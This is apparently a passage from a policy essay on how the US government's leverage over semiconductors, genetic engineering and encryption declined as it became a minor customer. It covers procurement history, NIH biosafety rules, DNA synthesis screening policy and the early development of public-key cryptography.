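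The largest early order came from the Air Force, for the computers in SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), an air-defence system that combined radar reports and displayed approaching aircraft on screens. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had developed the underlying computer with Navy and then Air Force money. IBM helped to design the production version, built 56 of them and earned over $500 million. At the peak, between 7,000 and 8,000 IBM employees worked on SAGE. The system was out of date when the Air Force finished it in 1963, because the Soviet threat had moved from bombers to missiles. But IBM had learned a great deal at public expense, and it used some of the technology in an airline reservation system that it marketed in 1964. Federal contracts still paid for about 35 percent of IBM's research and development in 1963, though the National Research Council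 dates the industry's independence from government money to the same few years.

### The first customer for the chip

An integrated circuit, or chip, puts many transistors and their connections on a single piece of semiconductor. Companies invented it largely with their own money. Slomovic's RAND paper *Anteing Up* (1988) recounts that Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated the first one in 1958 without government funding, though he knew that the armed forces wanted smaller electronics. The Army was meanwhile spending $26 million on a rival approach that failed. Robert Noyce, whose version at Fairchild Semiconductor was easier to manufacture, estimated that $2 million of government money had led to about $100 million of research spending. In *Integrated circuits in military equipment*, he attributed much of that to companies spending their own money because the military had shown interest.

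Civilian customers were wary at first. IBM, the largest private buyer of semiconductors, decided against integrated circuits for its new System/360 computers. The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) chose them in 1962 for the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer, and the Air Force soon did the same for the Minuteman II missile. Both took a considerable risk on an unproven part, and their orders moved integrated circuits into large-scale production.

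The government's share then fell every year. The figures below come from John Tilton's 1971 book *International Diffusion of Technology*, as Slomovic reproduces them. The government purchases for 1962 to 1964 are Tilton's estimates. They cover the Defense Department, NASA, the Atomic Energy Commission, the Central Intelligence Agency and the Federal Aviation Agency.

| Year | Government share | Shipments to the government ($ million) | All US chip shipments ($ million) |
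|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 100% | 4 | 4 |
| 1963 | 94% | 15 | 16 |
| 1964 | 85% | 35 | 41 |
| 1965 | 72% | 57 | 79 |
| 1966 | 53% | 78 | 148 |
| 1967 | 43% | 98 | 228 |
| 1968 | 37% | 115 | 312 |

Slomovic also writes that the government was the exclusive purchaser through most of 1964, but by Tilton's numbers that was true only in 1962. More importantly, the government's share fell even though its purchases grew almost thirtyfold in six years, because everyone else's grew from nothing to $197 million.

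By the 1980s, commercial demand had rapidly outstripped defence spending, according to the Mitchell Institute (2024). In *Semiconductor Industrial Base Focus Study*, an Institute for Defense Analyses report for the Pentagon, Radack, Cohen and colleagues (2016) estimated that the Defense Department accounted for just under 1 percent of a $333 billion world chip market. A fiscal 2015 budget document from the DMEA, the Pentagon's microelectronics office, put the share at less than 0.1 percent. The figures may differ depending on whether they include chips inside equipment that contractors supply.

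Fewer figures are available for the 2020s. Parallel's *Semiconductors Market Research Report*, a weak source, repeats an industry association's estimate that governments, including civilian agencies, accounted for 1.0 percent of world demand in 2024. *Global Semiconductor Market grows 26% in 2025 to $796B* (2026), from the industry's statistics body, WSTS, reports that government demand grew by 15 percent in 2025, while total sales grew by 26 percent to $796 billion. If both sources count governments in the same way, the government share fell to about 0.9 percent, and the defence share was smaller still. Much of the growth in non-government demand came from orders for AI data centres.

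### How a sole buyer gets its way

The simplest way for a buyer to influence a product is to specify what it must do and reject anything else. In the 1950s the armed forces wanted transistors that worked at temperatures too high for germanium, the usual material. They paid roughly twice the civilian price, and their demand helped move the industry to silicon. In the 1970s, however, commercial customers wanted large numbers of cheap parts and did not need radiation resistance. Chipmakers designed for those customers, and the chips in weapons fell behind.

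A sole buyer can also insist on a second supplier, so the inventor of a part must help another company make it. This protects the buyer if a factory burns down or the inventor raises its price. Slomovic found that young chip companies often welcomed the arrangement because customers trusted a new part more when a large, established firm also made it. But for a company with big civilian sales, it means opening its whole market to a competitor for the sake of one customer. Intel let other firms make its earlier processors but largely kept the 386, introduced in 1985, to itself.

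Advance payments are an effective incentive for firms that are short of cash. The government reduced its suppliers' risk by making progress payments while work was under way. But a modern chipmaker needs far more money than any defence programme could advance. Radack and colleagues reported in 2016 that a leading-edge factory cost over $10 billion and stayed at the leading edge for about five years. Companies told them that research funding alone would not get the Pentagon better access to production lines.

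Most weapons programmes need far fewer chips than a factory can make in one batch. Factories move silicon wafers in batches of 25, and one batch can yield about 100,000 small chips. Stopping the line to make a few hundred special parts leaves expensive machines idle.

By 1979 the government had lost access to the best chip designs. That year the Pentagon began the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit programme to regain it, at an eventual cost of almost $1 billion. It wanted participating companies to share their methods with other defence contractors but limit civilian use, because it feared the Soviet Union would copy the technology. The companies wanted to keep their methods to themselves and sell to civilian customers, who were their main market, and they had put in about $300 million of their own money. IBM combined the new technology with its proprietary designs, which the Pentagon could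 not make it share. Intel refused to take part and developed its own advanced processor. By 1988 only one aircraft, the F-111D, was receiving the new chips.

### The bargaining rule

A firm accepts a customer's condition when the business is worth more than the condition costs. In symbols, it accepts if

G > C + L

where G is its profit on sales to the government, C is the cost of complying, and L is the profit it would lose with other customers. It might lose those customers because a required security check slows deliveries, or because foreign buyers distrust a product that American officials have inspected.

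Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chip company sells $1 billion of chips a year and keeps a fifth of that as profit. The government asks for a security procedure that would cost $5 million a year and reduce the company's profit from other customers by 2 percent.

| | Government buys 90% | Government buys 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Profit on government sales (G) | $180 million | $2 million |
| Cost of complying (C) | $5 million | $5 million |
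| Profit lost elsewhere (L) | $0.4 million | $4 million |
| Result | The company accepts | The company refuses |

With these numbers, the company accepts if the government's share of sales is above about 4.4 percent. For any company, let P be its total profit, g the government's share of sales, and f the fraction of other profit at risk. The company accepts if gP > C + f(1 − g)P, or equivalently if g > (C + fP) / (P + fP). A growing civilian market weakens the government's bargaining position because G becomes a smaller part of the company's profit while L rises.

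Paying for compliance would not be enough at a 1 percent share, since the company would still lose $4 million elsewhere to protect $2 million. The government would have to cover the remaining loss too, which in this example means paying about 70 percent more for its chips. It sometimes does pay such premiums. From 2004, the Pentagon paid IBM to make sensitive chips in approved American plants under an arrangement called the Trusted Foundry. IBM still left the business in 2015, when it transferred its chip plants to GlobalFoundries, a company owned by the government of Abu Dhabi.

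The rule assumes that a company which refuses will lose the government's orders. If the armed forces cannot do without the product, the company can refuse and keep the sales. A company may also accept an unprofitable condition for reasons such as patriotism or prestige. Specialist suppliers find it easier to agree because they have few civilian customers to lose, and many supply the military with older technology. The rule applies equally to defence contracts with AI companies.

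A company that refuses to obey a law covering every sale risks losing its civilian profit as well as its government orders, so it has reason to comply however little the government buys. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, cannot escape the FAA's safety rules by selling only to airlines. A government that has become a minor customer can therefore still regulate an industry, but it needs legislation to do so because its contracts are no longer enough.

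### The Perry memorandum

On 29 June 1994 William Perry, the Secretary of Defense, accepted that the Pentagon had to buy more like other customers. His memorandum, reproduced in the Department of Defense's *Specifications & Standards* (1994), opens by calling for more access to the latest commercial technology. The department had about 31,000 military specifications and standards, which prescribed in minute detail how suppliers had to make and test things, according to the Clinton White House's *New Ways of Doing Business*. Officials had needed a reason to depart from them. Perry told the services to describe the performance they wanted or use commercial standards instead. They could use a military standard only "as a last resort, with an appropriate waiver", according to a later Pentagon memorandum that quotes his order and was reposted online by Bassman.

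Perry thought that the specifications had isolated defence suppliers from the rest of American industry. This raised costs, slowed delivery and left weapons with older technology than civilians could buy, the Los Angeles Times' *Perry Begins Overhaul of Defense Procurement* reported the next day. In Government Executive's *Reforming the Standards* (1996), he said that "we cannot afford the cost of a separate defense industrial sector". The Pentagon expected to save close to $1 billion a year, but there was reason for doubt. It had been trying to reduce its reliance on such standards for more than 20 years with only modest success, according to *DOD Begins Program to Reform Specifications and Standards* (1994), a report by Congress's auditors.

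The change was slower in software. The Pentagon required contractors to write its custom programs in Ada, a programming language it had commissioned. Perry's order left officials confused about whether this requirement still stood, and the memorandum that Bassman reposted confirmed that it did. The Pentagon dropped the requirement in 1997, when most commercial programmers were using other languages.

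The Pentagon got newer and cheaper parts but gave up much of its control over how long suppliers made them and who handled them. A commercial chip may go out of production after a few years, while a bomber can serve for fifty, so maintenance crews have to search dealers' stocks for old parts. In 2012 a Senate committee reported about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeit electronic parts in the defence supply chain. Perry's memorandum did not cause all of this, since chipmakers were losing interest in military customers anyway, but commercial buying left the Pentagon more dependent on a supply chain it did not supervise.

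The Pentagon remained an unusual customer even when it bought commercially. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) found that leading chip companies do not seek its business and sometimes avoid it because of the small orders, slow procurement, security requirements and export restrictions. The committee advised the Pentagon to become a "fast follower", which adopts new commercial chips before any other armed force, instead of expecting companies to follow its rules.

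### Nobody in charge of computer security

Throughout, the government was protecting its own purchases. A military specification binds the supplier only for the units the government orders, so reliability requirements for missile chips did not protect a bank's customers. Officials can use the government's buying power to protect the public, but the Atomic Energy Commission had already declined to do so for uranium miners.

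The National Bureau of Standards, a civilian laboratory in the Commerce Department, was the agency best placed to take a wider view. In the late 1940s it chose computer suppliers for other agencies and supervised construction. When a commercial order ran late, the bureau built a computer itself, which entered service in 1950. According to the National Research Council, the bureau then became caught up in disputes over science policy and battery additives, and its research funding fell sharply. In 1965 Congress gave it a role in setting computer standards, but only for the computers that federal agencies bought.

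By then several people could use one computer at once from distant terminals. A Pentagon task force led by Willis Ware, an engineer at RAND, examined the security risks and reported in February 1970. It found that existing technology could protect a computer if all its users had security clearances and worked at guarded terminals, but not if the computer also served uncleared users over ordinary telephone lines, as businesses increasingly wanted. The Ware report made recommendations for defence systems, and the Pentagon kept it classified until 1975.

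Ware later chaired a civilian committee on computerised personal records. In 1973 it proposed that no organisation should keep secret databases about people, and that people should be able to see and correct their records. Congress put these principles into the Privacy Act of 1974, but applied them almost entirely to federal agencies. Senator Sam Ervin's original bill would also have covered private databases and created a permanent privacy board. Congress dropped both provisions in favour of a temporary study commission. Credit reports and school records already had separate laws under different agencies, an early example of regulation divided by how records are used.

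The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, tried to use government purchasing to make commercial computers more secure. In 1983 its computer security centre published graded criteria for secure systems, known as the Orange Book, and offered to evaluate products against them. Evaluation was voluntary, and few companies wanted to meet the highest grades. Digital Equipment Corporation spent years on a highly secure system for its VAX computers and cancelled it in 1990, partly because it expected too few buyers.

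In September 1984, President Ronald Reagan put the NSA's director in charge of protecting federal computers that held classified or other sensitive information. In 1986 his national security adviser, John Poindexter, defined "sensitive" broadly enough to include economic, industrial and agricultural data. Officials visited companies that sold access to databases and asked about their users. Librarians, businesses and members of Congress objected to an intelligence agency supervising civilian information, and the White House withdrew Poindexter's definition in March 1987.

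Congress settled the contest in the Computer Security Act of 1987, which Reagan signed the following January. It made the National Bureau of Standards responsible for security standards on federal computers with sensitive but unclassified information, and required it to draw on the NSA's technical advice. The NSA kept responsibility for classified systems. Federal agencies had to identify their sensitive systems, write security plans and train their staff. In 1988 the bureau became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A year later it agreed to review its work with the NSA through a joint group with three members from each agency. Critics feared that this would let the NSA delay civilian standards, because the NSA had far more money and expertise than NIST.

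Both agencies' duties under the Act concerned the government's own computers. Neither agency could inspect the software a company sold to banks, order the company to fix a security flaw, or stop the sale.

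## Genetic engineering: research rules in 1976 and a division among agencies in 1986

The federal government paid for much of the early research in genetic engineering, but university scientists chose the experiments. The government did not order a product, as it had with missile chips, or own the laboratories, as it had at Hanford. The agency that funded the research wrote the first safety rules as a condition of its grants, so companies that took no grants did not have to follow the rules.

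Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from different sources with enzymes that recognise particular sequences, then joining the pieces with another enzyme. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, used this method to build new plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy when they divide. Bacteria carrying such a plasmid pass the added gene to their descendants and can make the protein it encodes. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, helped pay for the work, as did the National Science Foundation and a charity, the American Cancer Society.

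In 1971 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into the bacterium *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, another biologist, raised the first alarm. He pointed out that *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so an escaped strain might spread cancer genes. Berg postponed the experiment. After Cohen and Boyer's results, scientists also worried that someone would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics. In 1973 a group of them asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards.

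### The pause and Asilomar

In July 1974 an Academy committee under Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment: adding genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance to bacteria that did not naturally have them, and joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids. It also asked NIH to draw up guidelines. Nobody was legally required to comply, but there were no known violations. Few laboratories had the necessary skills, and most of them depended on public grants.

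About 140 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. A few lawyers and some journalists also attended. Berg and the other organisers noted in their *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that the techniques had "as yet" no practical application, so there was no industry to consult or resist.

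The participants agreed that most work should resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk. Physical containment ranged from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed rooms with airlocks. Biological containment meant using weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. Experiments with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens would have to wait. Several participants recalled that the lawyers' talk about who might sue them had made agreement easier.

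Critics objected that the scientists who wanted to do the experiments had also judged the risks, and that the organisers had kept deliberate misuse off the agenda. The first objection is weaker than it seems, because the scientists had delayed their own work and few other people understood it. The second objection became more important later, when governments began to worry about bioterrorism.

### NIH makes rules for its grantees

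NIH's advisory committee met the day after Asilomar ended, and NIH director Donald Fredrickson issued the guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment, and prohibited some experiments, including the release of engineered organisms into the environment. Each university had to set up a committee to check its laboratories.

NIH both promoted recombinant DNA research and policed it, much as the Atomic Energy Commission did with reactors, but its only real sanction was to withhold money. It used that sanction against Martin Cline, a Los Angeles physician who in 1980 tried recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without his university's approval. NIH later required institutions that took its money for recombinant research to apply its guidelines to all such work, whoever paid for it.

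Drug companies promised to follow the NIH guidelines voluntarily, much as AI companies later made safety commitments. The drug companies objected to a 10-litre limit on cultures, which was too small for manufacturing, and to disclosing plans that competitors might read. In 1980 NIH set up a scheme to review companies' plans while protecting their trade secrets. Companies had good reasons to take part, since they recruited from universities and feared lawsuits and legislation, but NIH could not punish a company that refused.

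### Why Congress did not bind everyone

In March 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that no existing law clearly covered all recombinant DNA research. Officials had considered using the government's power to control communicable diseases, but government lawyers doubted that this would survive a legal challenge, because nobody had shown that the organisms caused disease. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted an independent commission that could license and inspect laboratories and impose fines, which would have given the whole technology a risk owner.

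The bills failed partly because the research had begun to look less dangerous. In June 1977 infectious-disease specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. University scientists, including some who had called for the pause, lobbied against a new bureaucracy. Members of Congress also disagreed about whether a federal law should override stricter local ones. Kennedy withdrew his support for his own bill that September, and the narrower bills of 1978 never reached a floor vote. NIH then relaxed its guidelines.

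Congress declined to create a single owner of the risk mainly because scientists had persuaded it that the risk did not justify one. Commercial opposition does not explain this failure well, because most of the researchers worked in universities on public money and the biotechnology industry barely existed.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, a city of about 100,000 people, is home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its council halted the riskier experiments in 1976 and adopted an ordinance in February 1977 that applied the NIH guidelines, with some additions, to everyone in the city. This included private laboratories, which NIH could not compel to follow the guidelines.

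### Genentech and the patent on a bacterium

Boyer and the venture capitalist Robert Swanson founded Genentech in April 1976. Two years later its scientists and a California research hospital made human insulin in bacteria. The drug company Eli Lilly developed the product, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1982. The FDA needed no new law because it already had to approve every new medicine, however a company made it.

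In June 1980 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* that a company could patent a living organism. General Electric had applied for a patent on an oil-degrading bacterium that its scientist Ananda Chakrabarty had made by combining natural plasmids. Opponents had warned the court about the dangers of genetic research, but Chief Justice Warren Burger replied that these were a matter for Congress and the executive. That October Genentech sold shares to the public at $35, and within an hour they had reached $88. Investors could now fund work that had once needed a federal grant, and companies using only their money did not have to meet the conditions NIH attached to its grants.

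### The Coordinated Framework of 1986

Field tests exposed weaknesses in NIH's oversight. In 1983 NIH approved a University of California plan to spray potato plants with bacteria engineered to protect them from frost. Activists sued, and in 1984 a judge stopped the test because NIH had not properly studied the environmental effects. Companies without NIH money did not need its approval at all. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began regulating the bacteria by classifying them as a pesticide, and in 1986 it fined Advanced Genetic Sciences, a California company, for testing them on rooftop trees without a permit.

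In June 1986 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology. The framework called for agencies to judge a product by its characteristics and use, regardless of how it was made, and treated existing laws as sufficient. It therefore divided responsibility among the agencies according to a product's use.

| Agency | Existing laws | Engineered products covered |
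|---|---|---|
| FDA | Food and drug law | Medicines, medical devices, food and animal feed |
| EPA | Pesticide law and toxic substances law | Organisms that control pests, and microbes for some industrial uses |
| Agriculture Department | Plant pest and quarantine laws | Plants and other organisms that might harm crops |

The arrangement had advantages. The FDA already knew how to test a medicine, and a drug did not become more dangerous simply because bacteria had made it. But the laws were older than the technology, so the EPA had to treat living microbes as "chemical substances" to regulate them under the toxic substances law.

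StarLink, a maize that made its own insecticide, went through all three agencies. The Agriculture Department, which had authority over field trials because the inserted DNA included sequences from plant pests, cleared the crop for unrestricted planting in 1998. The EPA assessed the insecticidal protein. Because the protein digested slowly, as many food allergens do, the EPA allowed StarLink only in animal feed and industrial products. The FDA was responsible for food made from engineered crops, but its consultations with developers were voluntary.

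American grain handlers routinely mix maize from many farms. The EPA required StarLink to be kept separate, but it had no inspectors to check the thousands of farms and grain stores involved. It relied on the seed company to make sure that growers complied, and many growers did not know about the requirement. In September 2000 campaigners found traces of StarLink in taco shells, and food companies recalled hundreds of products. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tested people who reported allergic reactions and found no evidence that the protein had caused them. The EPA later stopped approving crops for feed alone.

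Some products escape review altogether. In 2011 the Agriculture Department decided it had no authority over a herbicide-resistant lawn grass because the developer, Scotts, had used no plant-pest DNA. The grass was neither a food nor a pesticide, so the other two agencies had no role either. The framework also left out experiments that would never lead to a product, including those that might make a pathogen more dangerous.

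### A law for listed pathogens

Congress dealt with part of that danger after someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, killing five people. A 2002 law requires anyone who possesses a listed "select agent", such as the anthrax bacterium or Ebola virus, to register with the CDC or the Agriculture Department. The FBI checks the people who will have access, and inspectors can visit. The rules apply equally to universities and private companies, and breaking them can be a crime. The CDC and the Agriculture Department therefore come close to being risk owners for the listed agents.

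Their authority covers only what is on the list. In December 2022 a city code officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a supposedly empty warehouse and found an unlicensed private laboratory with about a thousand mice and containers labelled with the names of various pathogens. The CDC reported finding no select agents there, although a congressional committee criticised it for not testing the samples. Federal prosecutors charged the operator with selling misbranded medical tests and lying to the FDA, which already regulated such tests. Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* also describes unlicensed laboratories that operated until someone discovered them by accident.

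### Funding conditions for dangerous research

In 2011 two teams, partly funded by the NIH, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters said such "gain-of-function" work helped them recognise dangerous strains early, while critics feared an accident or a copycat. Federal officials issued policies in 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, and enforced them mainly through research funding.

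President Trump kept that method in May 2025. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to write a new policy. It also gave them 180 days to produce a strategy for research without federal money, with a legislative proposal to fill any gaps in their authority.

The new policy arrived more than ten months late, on 20 July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars agencies from funding experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as increasing its transmissibility or recreating an extinct one. An independent board must review borderline proposals. Institutions that receive federal life-sciences money must also look for such research among their privately funded projects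 and report it every year. Institutions that violate the policy can lose their current funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

Laboratories without federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to do the same. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research would require further legislation. The policy leaves privately funded work for an interagency group to explore. A laboratory that has no grants and wants none loses only its chances of future federal funding or contracts if it refuses.

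Some scientists also criticize the ban. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology said the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research into detecting and treating disease. Projects that NIH had paused in 2025 were to stay paused until NIH set its own requirements, according to UCSF's *NIH Announces U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review committees.

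NIH is also replacing Fredrickson's 1976 guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposes a policy for all biohazards, with less paperwork for low-risk work. According to NIH's table of the changes (2026), the rules would remain a condition of its awards. NIH would cover more kinds of research but gain no new power over laboratories it does not fund.

### Mail-order DNA

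Biologists can now make a virus without a sample of it by ordering pieces of DNA from a company and assembling them, as a New York team did with poliovirus in 2002. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) describe in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* how private groups then developed software that suppliers could use voluntarily to check orders. In 2017 a Canadian team announced that, with funding from a drug company, it had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from purchased DNA.

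The Department of Health and Human Services published voluntary guidance for suppliers in 2010. In April 2024 the White House required its research grantees to buy only from suppliers that screened, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. In May 2025 Trump ordered that the framework be replaced within 90 days. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline.

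*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, published by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the new procedure. To sell to federal grantees, a supplier must verify its customers, keep records for at least eight years, and check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA. NIST will test the screening systems. New benchtop machines, which make DNA in the customer's laboratory, must run only jobs that a verified system has authorised. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

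*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports reactions from American specialists. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move from voluntary screening to verification, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that a terrorist could order many fragments below the 50-unit threshold from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that manufacturers need not replace the machines already in laboratories.

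### A private laboratory without federal money

The government's power over a privately funded laboratory depends on what the laboratory keeps, sells or releases.

| Authority | Can it compel the laboratory? |
|---|---|
| CDC and Agriculture Department | Yes, if it holds a select agent |
| FDA | Yes, if it makes medicines, medical tests or food, or tries a new drug on people |
| EPA and Agriculture Department | Yes, if it releases or sells an organism that their laws cover |
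| Occupational Safety and Health Administration | Yes, to protect employees |
| States and cities | Yes, where they have passed suitable laws |
| NIH | No |
| White House science office | No |
| NIST | No, though it can set standards for suppliers that want federally funded customers |

A company that alters an unlisted virus in its own building, with no plan to sell or release it, could avoid any federal review of the experiment. Prosecutors could charge its staff under the law against biological weapons, but they would have to show either that the staff meant the virus as a weapon or that its type or quantity was not reasonably justified by genuine research or another peaceful purpose.

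DNA suppliers are the nearest thing to a physical choke point, because far fewer companies sell long pieces of DNA than use them. ARI (2025), an advocacy group, urged the White House science office to approach Congress early and called for clearer authority to regulate DNA synthesis under the select-agent laws or a similar statute. On 29 January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would instead direct the Commerce Department to write binding rules. Suppliers would have to screen both orders and customers, whoever was paying.

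Major American suppliers support legislation that covers the whole market, according to NTI, because firms that screen orders now compete with others that don't. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that American rules could also spread screening abroad, since foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell in the United States. The House has a similar bill. Neither bill had become law when the November policy came out, and both will expire in January 2027 unless Congress passes them.

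## Strong encryption: how the state lost its monopoly

Encryption turns a message into text that nobody can read without a secret number, called the key. In the early 1970s the United States government, through the NSA, still had a near-monopoly on strong encryption. University researchers and companies ended that near-monopoly over the next 25 years. The NSA could not control encryption as the Atomic Energy Commission had controlled plutonium, because encryption is a mathematical method that people can copy or discover independently.

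### Sending secrets to strangers

In conventional encryption the sender and the recipient use the same key, so one of them must first get it to the other safely, for example by courier. In *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976), Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford pointed out that a network of n users contains (n² − n)/2 pairs who might want to talk privately. With 1,000 users, that makes 499,500 keys to deliver. Diffie and Hellman thought it unrealistic to expect businesses to wait for a courier before they first dealt with each other.

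Public-key encryption gives each user two related keys. Anyone can look up the public key and encrypt a message with it, but only the private key, which its owner never shares, can decrypt the message. The method is safe as long as nobody can work out the private key from the public one in a reasonable time.

Diffie and Hellman did not yet have a good way to build such a system, but they had a way for two people to agree on a secret key while an eavesdropper listens. Suppose Ann and Ben openly agree on the numbers 3 and 17. Ann secretly picks 6, calculates 3⁶ = 729, divides by 17 and sends Ben the remainder, 15. Ben secretly picks 7 and sends Ann the remainder from 3⁷, which is 11. Ann then raises Ben's 11 to the power 6, and Ben raises Ann's 15 to the power 7. Both divide by 17 and get a remainder of 8, which is their key. The eavesdropper has seen 3, 17, 15 and 11, but needs one of the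 secret powers. Finding it is easy here, but nobody knows a practical way to do it on an ordinary computer when the numbers have hundreds of digits.

In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT found a full public-key system, now called RSA after their initials. The user multiplies two large prime numbers, P and Q, and publishes the product N with another number, e. The user also chooses a private number d, such that d × e leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (P − 1)(Q − 1). To send a message M, someone calculates Mᵉ, divides it by N and transmits the remainder. The user raises that remainder to the power d and divides by N again, which leaves M as the remainder. For example, if the primes are 3 and 11, N is 33, and e and d can be 3 and 7. The message 4 is sent as 31, and 31⁷ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33. An outsider who could factor N into P and Q could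 calculate d, but no one has published a fast way to factor large numbers on an ordinary computer.

### The same discovery in secret

Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had already found both methods. James Ellis recalled in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that the armed forces struggled to manage the huge quantities of keys they needed. Like everyone else, he assumed that secure communication required a shared secret, until he read a wartime report from Bell Telephone. It described a method in which the recipient of a call adds noise to the line and then subtracts it, so that an interceptor hears only the noise. The recipient could therefore help to encrypt the message, and in January 1970 Ellis proved that something similar was possible in principle for written messages.

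Ellis left the practical work to better number theorists. In November 1973 Clifford Cocks wrote up a special case of RSA in which e equals N. Malcolm Williamson later devised the same key exchange as Diffie and Hellman, but did not write it up until August 1976, three months before their paper appeared. GCHQ said nothing publicly until December 1997, a month after Ellis died. Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

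In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier argued that the British had not seen their discovery as a solution to the problem of key management, and had not thought of digital signatures. His first point is hard to reconcile with Ellis's account, which begins with that problem. His second point is stronger, because Ellis does not mention signatures. Diffie and Hellman devoted part of their paper to them because businesses needed an electronic equivalent of a signed contract.

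GCHQ made the discovery first, but it did not build the encryption that the public uses. In *Front doors and strong locks*, a speech he gave as GCHQ's director, Hannigan (2016) said that the high cost of computer processing had made early development difficult, and admitted that the agency had not been keen to share its work with academics. The National Science Foundation funded the American researchers, and the Office of Naval Research also funded the work on RSA, but neither had kept the right to stop publication. Governments therefore paid for both versions but controlled only the secret one, and university researchers and then companies developed the public one.

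Congress had made atomic data secret no matter who produced it, but it had passed no such law for cryptography. *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article by Bomgardner from the NSA's history centre, reports that an NSA official, Andrew Arenth, recorded in October 1976 that the method was no longer secret.

### The Data Encryption Standard

Meanwhile, the government was choosing an encryption method for its own unclassified computer data. The National Bureau of Standards, later NIST, asked for proposals in 1973 and 1974 and chose a design from IBM. The bureau had little expertise in cryptography, so it asked the NSA to evaluate the design. The result became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977, and banks adopted it as well.

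The argument was mostly about the length of the key. A key of n bits is a string of n zeros and ones, so there are 2ⁿ possible keys, and each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. IBM had started from 64 bits, the NSA wanted 48, and they compromised on 56. Hellman and other critics suspected that the NSA had chosen a length it could break, and had perhaps added a hidden weakness. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) said that the NSA had convinced IBM a shorter key was sufficient, but had not tampered with the design.

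Later research partly vindicated the NSA. Around 1990 two Israeli academics, Eli Biham and Shamir, published a powerful method of attack and found that DES resisted it unusually well. IBM then disclosed that its designers had known of the method in 1974 and had kept it secret at the NSA's request. The NSA had therefore let IBM protect DES against a subtle attack that outsiders did not know about, while shortening the key, which made the simplest attack easier.

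At a workshop in 1976, scientists disagreed about how soon someone could build a machine to try every DES key. The bureau said its existing computers would need 17,000 years. Most participants expected a special machine to cost $10 million to $12 million and take six months to ten years to search all the keys. One participant thought that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do it in a day. Most of the scientists the Senate committee consulted considered DES more than adequate for five to ten years.

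### Warnings, secrecy orders and voluntary review

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which was about to hold a symposium on cryptography. He warned that authors might need government permission under the arms export rules. Vermeer attributes the warning to the NSA, but the Senate committee concluded that Meyer had acted on his own as an IEEE member. NSA officials were, however, considering the same use of the export rules. The symposium went ahead, although professors presented some graduate students' papers so that their universities would back them legally, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). The government took no action.

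The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 was a stronger tool, because it let the government forbid an inventor to disclose a patent application. In April 1978 George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, received such an order for an encryption device. So did Carl Nicolai and his partners, who had invented a voice scrambler for citizens' band and marine radio. Reason's *Data Privacy* reports that nobody told Nicolai's group who had asked for the order or why.

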